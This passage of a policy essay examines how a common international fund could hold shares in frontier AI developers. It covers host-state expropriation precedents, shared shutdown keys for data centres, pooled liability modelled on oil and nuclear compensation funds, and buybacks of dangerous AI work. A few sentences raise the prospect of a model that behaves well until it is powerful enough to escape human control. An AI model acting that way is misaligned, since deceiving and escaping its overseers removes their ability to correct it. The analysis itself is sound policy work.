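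In August, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite view of a parallel designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

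The exclusion shows how quickly a host can act and how slowly courts respond, though it did not ruin Anthropic's shareholders. It covers only the department's own work and its contractors' work for it, and investors still bought the company's record share offering in November. The dispute had nothing to do with foreign ownership, but the majority's reasoning could easily extend to it. If a developer's control over its own model can be a security risk, the department would have a stronger case against a developer in which foreign governments had votes. A fund with only profit rights would give the host less of a pretext.

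### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran's investment in Eurodif, a European company that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations, is the closest precedent for a state owning part of a strategic business that another state controls. France and several partners founded Eurodif in 1973 and built its plant in France. In 1974 Iran took over Sweden's 10 percent share under an agreement that also provided for five power stations, according to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*. Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif.

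According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the Eurodif plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini's government, which had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel.

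Eurodif and Sofidif demanded compensation. A Paris commercial court froze Iran's stake and suspended repayment of the loan, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986) reported. The law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* puts the amount withheld provisionally at nine billion francs. The French commission owed this money and the French state had guaranteed it, so a French court was letting France keep what it owed while French companies pursued their claims. Iran claimed sovereign immunity, but in 1984 France's highest court held that creditors can seize a foreign state's assets if the state has committed them to the commercial activity in dispute.

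In October 1986 France and Iran announced a settlement, which French officials hoped would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon. Iran's news agency said the following month that France had repaid $330 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The two sides argued over the rest for another five years. In October 1991 arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French firms $716 million for a cancelled power station, as MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reported.

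In the final settlement, at the end of 1991, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and kept its indirect shareholding. By then it also wanted the uranium, but France refused, arguing that the supply contract had expired in 1990. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so the $1.6 billion bought less than 60 percent of what the Shah's $1 billion would have bought that year.

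Iran broke the contract first, and the French companies had real losses, so this was not a simple expropriation. Still, much of the case carries over to AI. The host's courts decided whether the host had to pay. Iran kept its title throughout but could not use the asset for years, and money proved easier to recover than the product. The same might happen to a member that had counted on access to a developer's models. The dispute also took 12 years, which could be longer than the whole transition to transformative AI. Arms Control Today reports that Iran cites the episode as proof that it must enrich its own uranium. A country whose AI shares became worthless might likewise decide to build its own developer, adding to the race.

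Other features of Iran's case would not apply to an AI fund. Most of Iran's money was a loan, so France owed a fixed sum that it could eventually repay, but a share has no such sum. Iran also bargained alone, whereas a common fund could have dozens of governments behind it. And France could settle without giving up any lasting superiority over its partners, because the uranium gave it none.

Eurodif operated under French law alone. Its competitor Urenco operates under an agreement among Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which gives the partners more equal standing. A common fund could ask for a similar agreement before investing.

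### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, as much as the common fund in the example would own. Most of the reserves were in the European Union, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Russia still legally owned the frozen assets, but the EU treated the exceptional income from them as Euroclear's. In 2024 the G7 governments agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to repay the loan from that income.

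In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russian assets indefinite. EU leaders also considered using the assets to finance a much larger loan to Ukraine, but Belgium feared that it would be liable if Russia won in court, and the leaders chose to borrow €90 billion instead. After almost four years of war, respect for property had protected Russia's title to the assets but not its access to them or the income from them, and members of an AI fund would mainly want the income.

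A common fund offers some protection because the fund itself would own the shares. A host in conflict with one member could not easily freeze that member's portion without freezing everyone's. The host would probably ask the fund to withhold that member's payments instead, so the members should agree in advance when the fund may do so and who keeps the money in the meantime.

### Treaties, pledges and property law

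An investment treaty lets a foreign investor take a host state to international arbitration if the state expropriates its property or treats it unfairly. Arbitrators can look past the form of a measure. In 2014 a tribunal awarded more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, finding that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt the company. Russia had still not paid when it lost its last Dutch appeal in 2025. Treaties also give the least protection where an AI fund would need it. The standard American treaty text exempts measures that a government itself considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other.

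Bostrom argues that established property rights are more durable than new international institutions. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their atomic cooperation after the war. Congress ended it in 1946, and Britain had to spend heavily to recreate a technology it had helped develop. Treaties approved by the Senate are somewhat safer, but under American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and Congress cannot repeal it by ordinary law.

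This is a good argument against outright seizure, but a host is least likely to need that method. It could instead impose a tax, ban exports or withdraw a government contract, which courts do not ordinarily treat as takings. Bostrom also acknowledges that emergency laws have allowed the US government to freeze foreign assets. His view that the Fifth Amendment protects foreign states that own shares is doubtful. In a 2002 case against Libya, the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign state is not a "person" with a right to due process under the amendment, and the compensation clause refers to "private property". A fund might therefore do better to hold its shares through members' pension funds or a private trust.

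A host could also promise by law not to nationalise developers, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. A later legislature can repeal such a law, but a contract is harder to escape. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress withdrew favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised savings banks by contract. A common fund should therefore ask for a contract that names the forbidden measures and sets the compensation for each.

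### Shareholders in the host state

Bostrom considers wide share ownership in the developer's home country an important protection for foreign shareholders. Politicians, business leaders and ordinary savers who own shares in a developer will resist measures that make those shares less valuable. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts sometimes take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason.

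Having domestic shareholders protects foreign ones only against measures that would hurt both. It should work fairly well against a general tax on profits or a demand for free shares for the state. It does nothing against a dividend tax on foreigners, and domestic investors might welcome a forced sale of foreigners' shares that let them buy cheaply. The contract with the host country should concentrate on measures aimed at foreigners, since nobody in that country has much reason to oppose them.

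### Data centres abroad and shared switches

A developer could place data centres and copies of its models in several countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promises. This would work better if more of the industry were abroad. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reports that most advanced AI computing clusters are on American soil, so the United States would still have most of its computing power if it lost every foreign site. It would also keep its own copies of the models. Each copy abroad would also be another target for thieves.

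Bostrom also suggests letting several countries jointly switch off data centres in the host state. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while at least N messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down once any six countries stopped sending messages. A higher minimum would make the threat easier to carry out, but also easier for a few countries to abuse.

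The host's engineers would have physical control of the machines and might remove the members' off-switch, unless it were built so deeply into the chips that replacing it took months. Using the switch would also stop the members' own dividends. They would lose little if the host had already taken everything, but if it had taken only half, they might prefer to keep the other half. Washington is also unlikely to accept such switches. American courts have let the military exclude a model because an American company had built restrictions into it, and a foreign off-switch would be a far more obvious risk.

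### Data centres within a rival's reach

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, takes the idea of mutual exposure furthest. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, then put their new data centres where the other side could reach them. In the central passage, which the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, China builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia, and both host countries receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. If the agreement collapses, China destroys its data centres in Canada before America and Canada can capture them, and America does the same in Mongolia before China can capture its data centres there. The scenario's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each side's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep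 running.

Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that a state might need days to detect a violation and more days to destroy the data centres, by which time the cheater could have copied its improved models elsewhere. He worries most that a state would be unwilling to punish a cheat because it would lose its own data centres in return, just as fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking. China would also go from about half of America's computing power to a tenth, because each side would be left with reserves in proportion to what it owned before the agreement.

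Plan A aims to prevent a secret dash for superhuman AI, but its placement of the machines could also serve as security for foreign shareholders. Bostrom's keys would spread the power to halt machines among many countries, whereas Plan A gives it to the two strongest, which are better able to use it. However, shared ownership would weaken the threat to destroy the machines, because a state that owned a fifth of its rival's developers would be destroying some of its own property.

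The threat is also far too large for most disputes about shares. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A has no way to settle disagreements short of destruction, and that leaders would hesitate to sign without one. One of the scenario's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. That may be a fair defence of an emergency agreement to avoid catastrophe, but a fund would face smaller disputes every year, such as a late dividend or a new tax. It would need arbitrators and proportionate penalties, such as the right to collect missed payments from a deposit held abroad. A deposit equal to two years of the dividends in the earlier table would be $15.8 billion, enough to deter a small breach but not the seizure of a stake worth hundreds of billions.

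### Property rights after superhuman AI

Bostrom intends open shareholding mainly for the period before AI far surpasses people in every field. After that, he expects governance may have to change fundamentally, perhaps with advice from the AI. Shareholders would therefore be relying on property law up to the point when their shares might become most valuable.

There is good reason to doubt that the law would still protect foreign shares once AI could do most people's work. Governments obey courts partly because they depend on investors, taxpayers, officials and soldiers who expect them to, and a government with such AI would depend on these people less. Domestic shareholders would lose much of their influence for the same reason. If the AI escaped human control, nobody's shares would be safe. A government might still respect property out of habit or principle, or because its own supporters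 owned a great deal of it, but a fund cannot guarantee any of these.

A fund can reduce its exposure by taking money out early. If it sold a tenth of its remaining shares each year and invested the proceeds outside the host state, it would have sold 41 percent of its original shares after five years and 65 percent after ten. It would then receive less of any later gains, since a fund that began with 10 percent of each developer would own 5.9 percent after five years.

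## How to share losses as well as gains

Selling shares early protects a fund's members from a host state that breaks its promises, but it doesn't help people a developer harms. Ordinary shares spread profits much better than they spread damage, because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose.

If an accident at one developer ruined all three companies, Norway would lose its tenth of the common fund, worth $30 billion. Other people could lose far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI, puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. A pandemic that someone created with an AI model's help might cost as much.

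### What shareholders can lose

Limited liability also distorts decisions about safety. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could remove a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion accident by delaying a release for testing, at a cost of $20 billion. On average, the delay would prevent $100 billion of harm but save the shareholders only $10 billion, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Since the delay would cost more than it saved them, they would rather skip the tests.

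A common fund might decide differently. If the accident would ruin all three developers, testing would save the fund $3 billion on average, more than the $2 billion it would bear of the cost of delay, so it would favour testing. If only the developer at fault would fail, testing would save the fund just $1 billion, and it too would want to skip the tests. Common ownership makes shareholders care about harm to other developers, but not about harm to anyone else.

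A designer has to deal with three kinds of loss. The fund's members already share any fall in the developers' share prices, because the fund owns shares in them. If all three developers lost 40 percent of their value, the fund would lose $120 billion and Norway $12 billion. Damage that money can repair, such as emptied bank accounts or a wrecked power grid, requires someone to pay what the developer cannot. Compensation would not work after a catastrophe that killed most people, because too few would be left to pay or receive it.

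For repairable damage, much depends on how large a bill a developer could pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but small start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI, then valued at about $60 billion and $300 billion, were harder to judge. Both valuations have since passed $1 trillion, so a $20 billion bill would probably not ruin either company now.

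A bill of $200 billion still might, because a high valuation is not cash. Much of what these companies own is software and know-how, and their staff can leave for a competitor at any time. Investors would also pay much less for new shares after a disaster.

### How oil importers pay for spills

States have pooled liability for spills of heavy oil from tankers since 1978 through the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds. The shipowner pays first, whether or not it was at fault, according to the IOPC Funds' *Financial Review* (2026). It must carry insurance but can usually limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. The 1992 Fund then brings the total available for one incident to about £211 million. For states that choose to join it, a Supplementary Fund raises the total to about £780 million (IOPC Funds, 2025).

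Both funds get their money from oil importers, meaning anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Governments report the amounts of oil, and the importers pay the funds directly. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives total compensation since 1978 as £823 million. The Supplementary Fund has never had to pay compensation.

The funds can pay even when nobody can identify who is responsible. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream sank off Tobago and spilled about 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid TT$44 million (about US$6.5 million). An AI fund could face a similar case if someone stole a model and set it loose anonymously.

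When the party that caused the damage has a low liability limit, others have to pay more of the compensation. The owner of the Terranova, a small tanker that sank in Manila Bay in 2024, was legally liable for at most about £4.7 million. But under a voluntary agreement among owners of small tankers, the owner and its insurer will reimburse the 1992 Fund for compensation up to about £21 million.

Even this well-established system has trouble getting information from governments. At the end of 2025, 30 of the 1992 Fund's 123 member states had not filed all their oil reports. If a state is two years behind, the fund delays payment of the government's own clean-up claims, but fishermen and hotels can still collect. An AI fund could likewise delay payments to governments that fail to report, without penalizing victims.

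Membership is a more serious problem for anyone copying the system, because the United States is only an observer and China has joined only for Hong Kong. Oil importers elsewhere can finance the funds without them, but an AI levy without both countries would miss most of the leading developers. Sanctions could also disrupt payments. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* records a concern that the 1992 Fund might have to pay more after a spill of Russian oil if the shipowner or insurer could not open the necessary bank accounts.

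### How states and reactor owners share nuclear losses

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, requires governments to help pay for nuclear accidents. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, a plant's operator is solely liable for an accident, regardless of fault. The state where the plant stands must ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (about £312 million) are available for compensation. If the damage exceeds this amount, all member states contribute public money, and those with nuclear power stations provide more than 90 percent of it. Half of this shared money is normally for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

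The sums are small. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) estimated the shared fund at £120 million per incident and Britain's share at £6.6 million. The Treasury has approved Britain's share as a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if an accident happens, so Britain does not have to set the money aside. Members do not appear to have had to pay anything so far.

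In January 2026 the 12 members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation adopted an amendment to exempt states without reactors from contributing to its shared fund. It will take effect once all 12 have ratified it. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), the exemption will cost the fund about £4,000 per incident and make it easier for such states to join. An AI fund could exempt poor states without AI developers just as cheaply.

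The American system for nuclear accidents, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is much larger. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit for one accident at $16.3 billion, including a 5 percent surcharge. Above that limit, Congress would decide whether to provide more. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

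The industry has never needed the second layer. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| System | Pays first | Pays next | Limit for one accident | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil funds | Shipowner and its insurer | Oil importers | £780 million | £823 million since 1978, not counting shipowners' payments |
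| Nuclear convention | Operator, with a state guarantee | Member states | About £430 million, more if the host state sets a higher minimum | Apparently nothing |
| Price-Anderson | The site's insurers | All reactor owners | $16.3 billion | $151 million in the first 43 years |

The last figure comes from the American Nuclear Society. These systems have paid reliably, but none has faced a loss on the scale of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

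### An order of payment for AI

A $200 billion AI accident would cost about 200 times as much as the oil funds can pay for one spill. The same sequence of payments could still work with larger sums if a treaty settled who must pay first. The nuclear convention makes one party solely liable, so victims don't have to prove which of several companies was at fault. For AI, that party could be the developer, which could later recover money from a customer that had misused its model. Because an AI agent could cause harm in dozens of countries at once, the fund should probably pay wherever the damage occurs, as the oil funds do in their member states.

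The following example again uses the three developers, one of whom is at fault. The $20 billion of insurance is Trout's estimate of the market's limit, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Order | Who pays | Amount | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer, until it has nothing left | $60 billion | $140 billion |
| 2 | Its insurers | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| 3 | The other two developers, through a levy over five years | $50 billion | $70 billion |
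| 4 | The common fund's members, on demand | $70 billion | None |

The developer's shareholders lose everything before anyone else contributes, so the insurance protects victims instead of the company. Because few developers would buy such a policy voluntarily, the treaty would have to make it compulsory.

The levy would cost each of the other two developers $5 billion a year. It would give them a reason to monitor each other's safety. But a careful company might have to pay for a careless one, and a developer already losing money might struggle to find the cash. Extending the levy to chipmakers, data-centre owners or the largest business users of AI would spread the cost, much as the oil funds charge importers instead of shipowners.

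With ordinary shares, Norway would lose its $10 billion stake in the failed developer and owe nothing more. Under this scheme, it would also owe a tenth of the members' contribution, or $7 billion, and its shares in the other developers would bear $0.5 billion of the levy. The United States, which supplied a fifth of the fund's money in the earlier example, would owe $14 billion.

Victims would also need money before the levy had raised it. In the first year the levy would bring in only $10 billion, so members would have to advance the other $40 billion and recover it later. Norway would initially pay $11 billion, equal to 11 years of dividends at the rate in the earlier example.

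Some members might refuse to pay. The fund could keep their dividends or sell their shares, but an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of those shares just when the fund needed the money. A reserve in other assets would be safer. If the fund put a fifth of its $10 billion annual payout into government bonds, it would have $20 billion after ten years, before interest, which is less than a third of the $70 billion.

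If members divided both profits and losses by population, Ethiopia would owe about $1.1 billion, equal to seven years of its payouts. It would probably not join on those terms. Exempting it would raise the other members' bills by less than 2 percent.

### Proposals for liability and insurance

American law doesn't yet settle who would have to pay first. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that senior figures in the Trump administration preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that courts had few precedents for deciding whether a developer or its customer was responsible for a rogue agent, or how careful a developer had to be.

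Some members of Congress want clearer liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. A bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

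Liability can also make companies secretive, since a frank report on an accident may become evidence against them. In November, officials on the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A narrower protection might be enough. A law could stop plaintiffs from using reports that companies file promptly in court, while leaving the companies liable for the harm.

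Insurers have been retreating from AI, though a compensation scheme would need them to cover it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build an American market for AI insurance. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude war and the failure of critical infrastructure, two of the ways an AI accident could become very expensive.

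Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to inspect each other and share the cost of safety research. American nuclear operators already have a mutual. But if a mutual had only a few members, all racing to release new models, they might agree to be lenient with each other. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might profit from a mandate.

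Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. Investors in them receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that no such bonds exist for AI because nobody has agreed on what event should trigger them. A provider's outage may be a poor trigger, because a long outage might cost insurers little and a model might do enormous damage without one.

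### Whether a backstop encourages recklessness

Trout and colleagues propose that governments pay for losses too large for developers and insurers to cover. The usual objection is moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else will bear the cost. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened when the US government supported terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001. They call that support "a straight subsidy".

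Trout and colleagues reply that governments already back important industries and cannot convincingly promise to let them fail. An explicit backstop at least lets a government charge for its protection and demand safety measures in return. They add that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net income. Critics of the system still consider its cap on liability a subsidy, because reactor owners do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

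The danger depends largely on whom the backstop protects. In the testing example, skipping the tests exposed the developer's shareholders to an average loss of $10 billion. A promise to pay victims only after the company had failed would leave that loss unchanged. A rule that capped the company's liability at $200 billion and kept it in business would reduce the loss to $2 billion. The fund's members should therefore use their capital to compensate victims and never to rescue a developer. Because the members would owe money after an accident, they would also have a financial reason to insist on caution, which would partly offset their interest in higher profits.

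### Catastrophes that nobody could pay for

No realistic payment arrangement could cover a $10 trillion accident, and after human extinction there would be no courts, insurers or victims to compensate. Developers' staff would fear such an outcome for their own sake, but a promise to pay afterwards would not add to that fear. Charges and rules can influence a developer's decision only if they take effect before it acts.

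Trout suggests that a government could charge developers premiums based on the danger they create, in effect a tax on risk, even for disasters that no insurance could repair. In the testing example, the developer's shareholders would lose a net $10 billion by delaying. A charge of more than $10 billion for releasing the model untested would make testing the better choice. A charge that the developer had to pay whether or not it tested the model would not affect the decision.

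The charge would have to be $90 billion to reflect all the harm that the developer could not pay for. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the charge would be $9 billion, and the developer would release the model untested. Both the charge and the developer's decision therefore depend on an estimate of that chance, which nobody can check against past catastrophes.

Setting conditions for developers avoids the need to put a price on the danger. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Officials would still have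 to judge how much evidence was enough, but developers would have to produce it first.

Courts could also award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues describe this proposal, which comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would have to average $10 billion per accident. If there were only 20, the average would have to be $500 billion, which many developers could not pay. The method therefore suits dangers that cause many such accidents for each catastrophe.

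Trout expects precautions against insurable disasters to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that they share causes. This is plausible for poor security, which could lead to either. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, because insurers would have no earlier accidents to learn from. For that danger, a common fund could refuse to commit its members' capital until a developer had passed independent tests. The refusal would stop a release only if the host state required developers to have this cover to operate.

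## How to pay developers to leave dangerous work

In a buyback, a government, a group of governments or the common fund pays a developer to give up dangerous work, whereas a charge on risky releases makes the developer pay to go ahead. The buyer has to define the work, agree on a price, choose between cash and shares, check that the work has stopped and keep the developer from starting again. Nobody appears to have bought a developer out of dangerous AI work yet, so the evidence comes from other industries and from calculations.

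### Defining the work

An inspector must be able to tell whether the developer has stopped, and the easiest thing to measure is the computing power used to train a model. Scher and colleagues use this measure in the treaty they drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could keep running their existing models, and medical software and self-driving cars could get exemptions. A buyer could put the same terms in a contract.

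A fixed limit on computing power weakens with time, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could reach the ability that today's limit allows with about 1/243 of the calculations. The contract would have to lower the limit regularly or also restrict research. The MIRI draft does both, and its research restrictions cover more efficient training, kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips.

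Giving up all of that would remove most of a developer's chance of winning the race, so a buyer might prefer to pay it to give up something narrower, such as using AI to design its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could multiply as the models build new ones. If giving up this method cut a developer's chance of winning the $1,800 billion prize from one in three to one in five, the price would be $240 billion instead of $600 billion. But the buyer would then have to check whether the developer's research used AI in this way, which is much harder than measuring the size of a training run.

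### The price of one exit, and of three

In the three-developer example, each company has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth $600 billion. If developer A sells its chance and leaves, B and C each have a one-in-two chance of winning the same prize, worth $900 billion to each of them. Each company is now worth $1,300 billion in total, so selling a 2 percent stake raises $26 billion instead of $20 billion. The buyer has paid A $600 billion and unintentionally added another $600 billion to the combined value of A's rivals.

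A buyer that wants to end the race has to keep going.

| Seller | Chance of the prize before selling | Price | Gain to remaining rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One in three | $600 billion | $600 billion |
| Second | One in two | $900 billion | $900 billion |
| Third | Certain | $1,800 billion | None |
| All three in turn | | $3,300 billion | |

Making one offer to all three developers at the same time would cost only $1.8 trillion, because each would be selling a one-in-three chance. That is still close to the $2.1 trillion in Norway's sovereign wealth fund. If the only danger were a $10 trillion accident, the purchase would have to cut its probability by 18 percentage points to be worth it. If each developer overestimated its chance as one in two, the price would rise to $2.7 trillion.

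Buying out just one developer might still do some good. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 75 percent with three. However, Gan compares races that start with different numbers of developers. If A were bought out partway through a race, B and C could hire its engineers and rent its unused data centres, which would undo part of the benefit.

The buyer also knows less than the seller. Suppose A has privately discovered that its latest methods don't work and that its real chance of success is one in ten. That chance is worth $180 billion, so A will accept an offer of $600 billion. A developer that has just made a breakthrough will refuse the same offer, so the buyer may be paying the least dangerous competitor to leave.

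### Holdouts

A developer that expects the buyer to purchase its rivals too would prefer to sell last. A has little reason to take $600 billion now if it could get $1,800 billion after B and C have sold. If all three reason this way, none of them will sell.

The buyer can remove the reward for waiting by making an offer that lapses unless all three developers accept. A developer that refuses returns to a three-way race, where its chance is worth $600 billion, so it gains by accepting any larger payment. But this gives each developer a veto. If the developers knew that the buyer would pay up to $3,000 billion to end the race, the last to sign could demand much of the $1,200 billion difference between that limit and their combined $1,800 billion. A published price and a firm deadline would help only if the developers believed that the buyer would walk away.

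States can hold out too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a halt that would end only when countries had set up a single global AI project. If the rules required a particular state to join, that state would have considerable influence over how long the halt lasted.

### Firms that take the leavers' place

The prize would remain after all three developers had left. A new company with a one-in-ten chance of winning it could ask the buyer to pay for that chance too, which would be worth $180 billion. Some firms might enter only to be bought out. If it cost $10 billion to build a convincing developer, and its founders saw a one-in-five chance of selling it for $180 billion, they would build it because they could expect $36 billion in return.

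Governments have met this problem when paying fishermen to retire their boats. Clark, Munro and Sumaila showed in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (2005) that fishermen who expect a buyback have reason to invest in more boats beforehand. Idle boats can also replace the ones that are retired. In the 1990s the US government spent about $24 million to retire 79 boats that had been catching cod and similar fish off New England. Congress's audit office reported in 2000 that 62 previously inactive boats had since begun catching those fish. The active fleet had therefore shrunk by only 17 boats, at about $1.4 million each, though the newcomers may have caught less than the boats they replaced.

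A Pacific buyback in 2003 had better protection against newcomers, because the number of permits was already limited and the law barred the purchased boats from fishing again. The government paid about $46 million for 91 trawlers and their permits. It chose among the owners' bids by comparing each price with the value of the boat's past catch, so it got the largest reduction in fishing for its money. Fishermen who stayed voted to repay about $36 million through a fee on their catch, since they would have more fish to themselves.

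An AI buyback could copy all of these features if a host state required a licence for dangerous work and refused to issue new ones. Without the licence requirement, the buyback would look more like New England's. It should also pay developers only for stopping work they were already doing on some past date.

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal!*, offers a theory of which sellers to approach first. If a group of countries mines less coal to protect the climate, the world price rises and mines elsewhere that were barely worth opening become profitable. Their output then offsets part of the reduction. Harstad proposes that the group buy those barely profitable deposits first and leave the coal in the ground. If coal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $95 to extract from a given deposit, the right to extract it is worth only $5 a tonne. Once the group owns such deposits, it can cut its own production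 without other producers making up the difference.

In AI, the equivalent of the barely profitable mine is the company just behind the leaders. Suppose investors give a fourth developer a 2 percent chance of winning. Its prospects are worth $36 billion today, but they could be worth up to $1,800 billion once the leaders have left. A buyer should therefore sign up the followers before it makes the leaders an offer. However, there could be many followers, and those that expected the leaders to leave would ask for more than $36 billion. Unlike a coal deposit, a retired developer can also be replaced, because a few of its former engineers can found a new one.

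### Cash or shares

The simplest payment is cash, which suits shareholders who want to leave AI altogether but gives them no stake in how the rest of the industry does. A seller that later broke its promise and rejoined B and C in an equal race would keep its $600 billion and regain a chance of winning worth another $600 billion.

The buyer could instead pay A's owners in shares of B and C that entitle them to a third of the prize, which is also worth $600 billion. If A returned to the race, its owners would regain a chance worth $600 billion, but their shares would fall to $400 billion because B and C would be less likely to win. Paying in shares would therefore cut the gain from returning from $600 billion to $400 billion, which weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it.

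B and C could pay for A's exit out of what they gain from it. Each gains $300 billion when A leaves, which together equals A's price of $600 billion, so they could pay the full price and be no worse off than before. The common fund could not cover the price from its own holdings, since a tenth of B and C would be worth $260 billion after A's departure. A government could collect the rest by a levy, as one did from the Pacific fishermen.

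But rivals can fund exits only until one developer is left, because no rival remains to gain from the last one leaving. Such payments could turn a race into a monopoly but could not stop the dangerous work. A buyer that wanted every developer to stop would need outside money, and it would have to pay in cash or in claims on something other than the prize, since no one would be left to win it.

### Checking that the work has stopped

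A developer's ability to do dangerous work depends on its chips, staff, models and knowledge. A buyer can check some of these much more easily than others. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that can be copied.

| What the developer has | What it would promise | What a buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | To train nothing above the limit | Use of chips in large data centres, but not in small hidden clusters |
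| Staff | To do only permitted work | Where people work, but not everything they work on |
| Model weights | Not to sell them or train them further | Use of declared copies, but not whether others exist |
| Research results | Not to publish or sell them | Publications and licences, but not private conversations |

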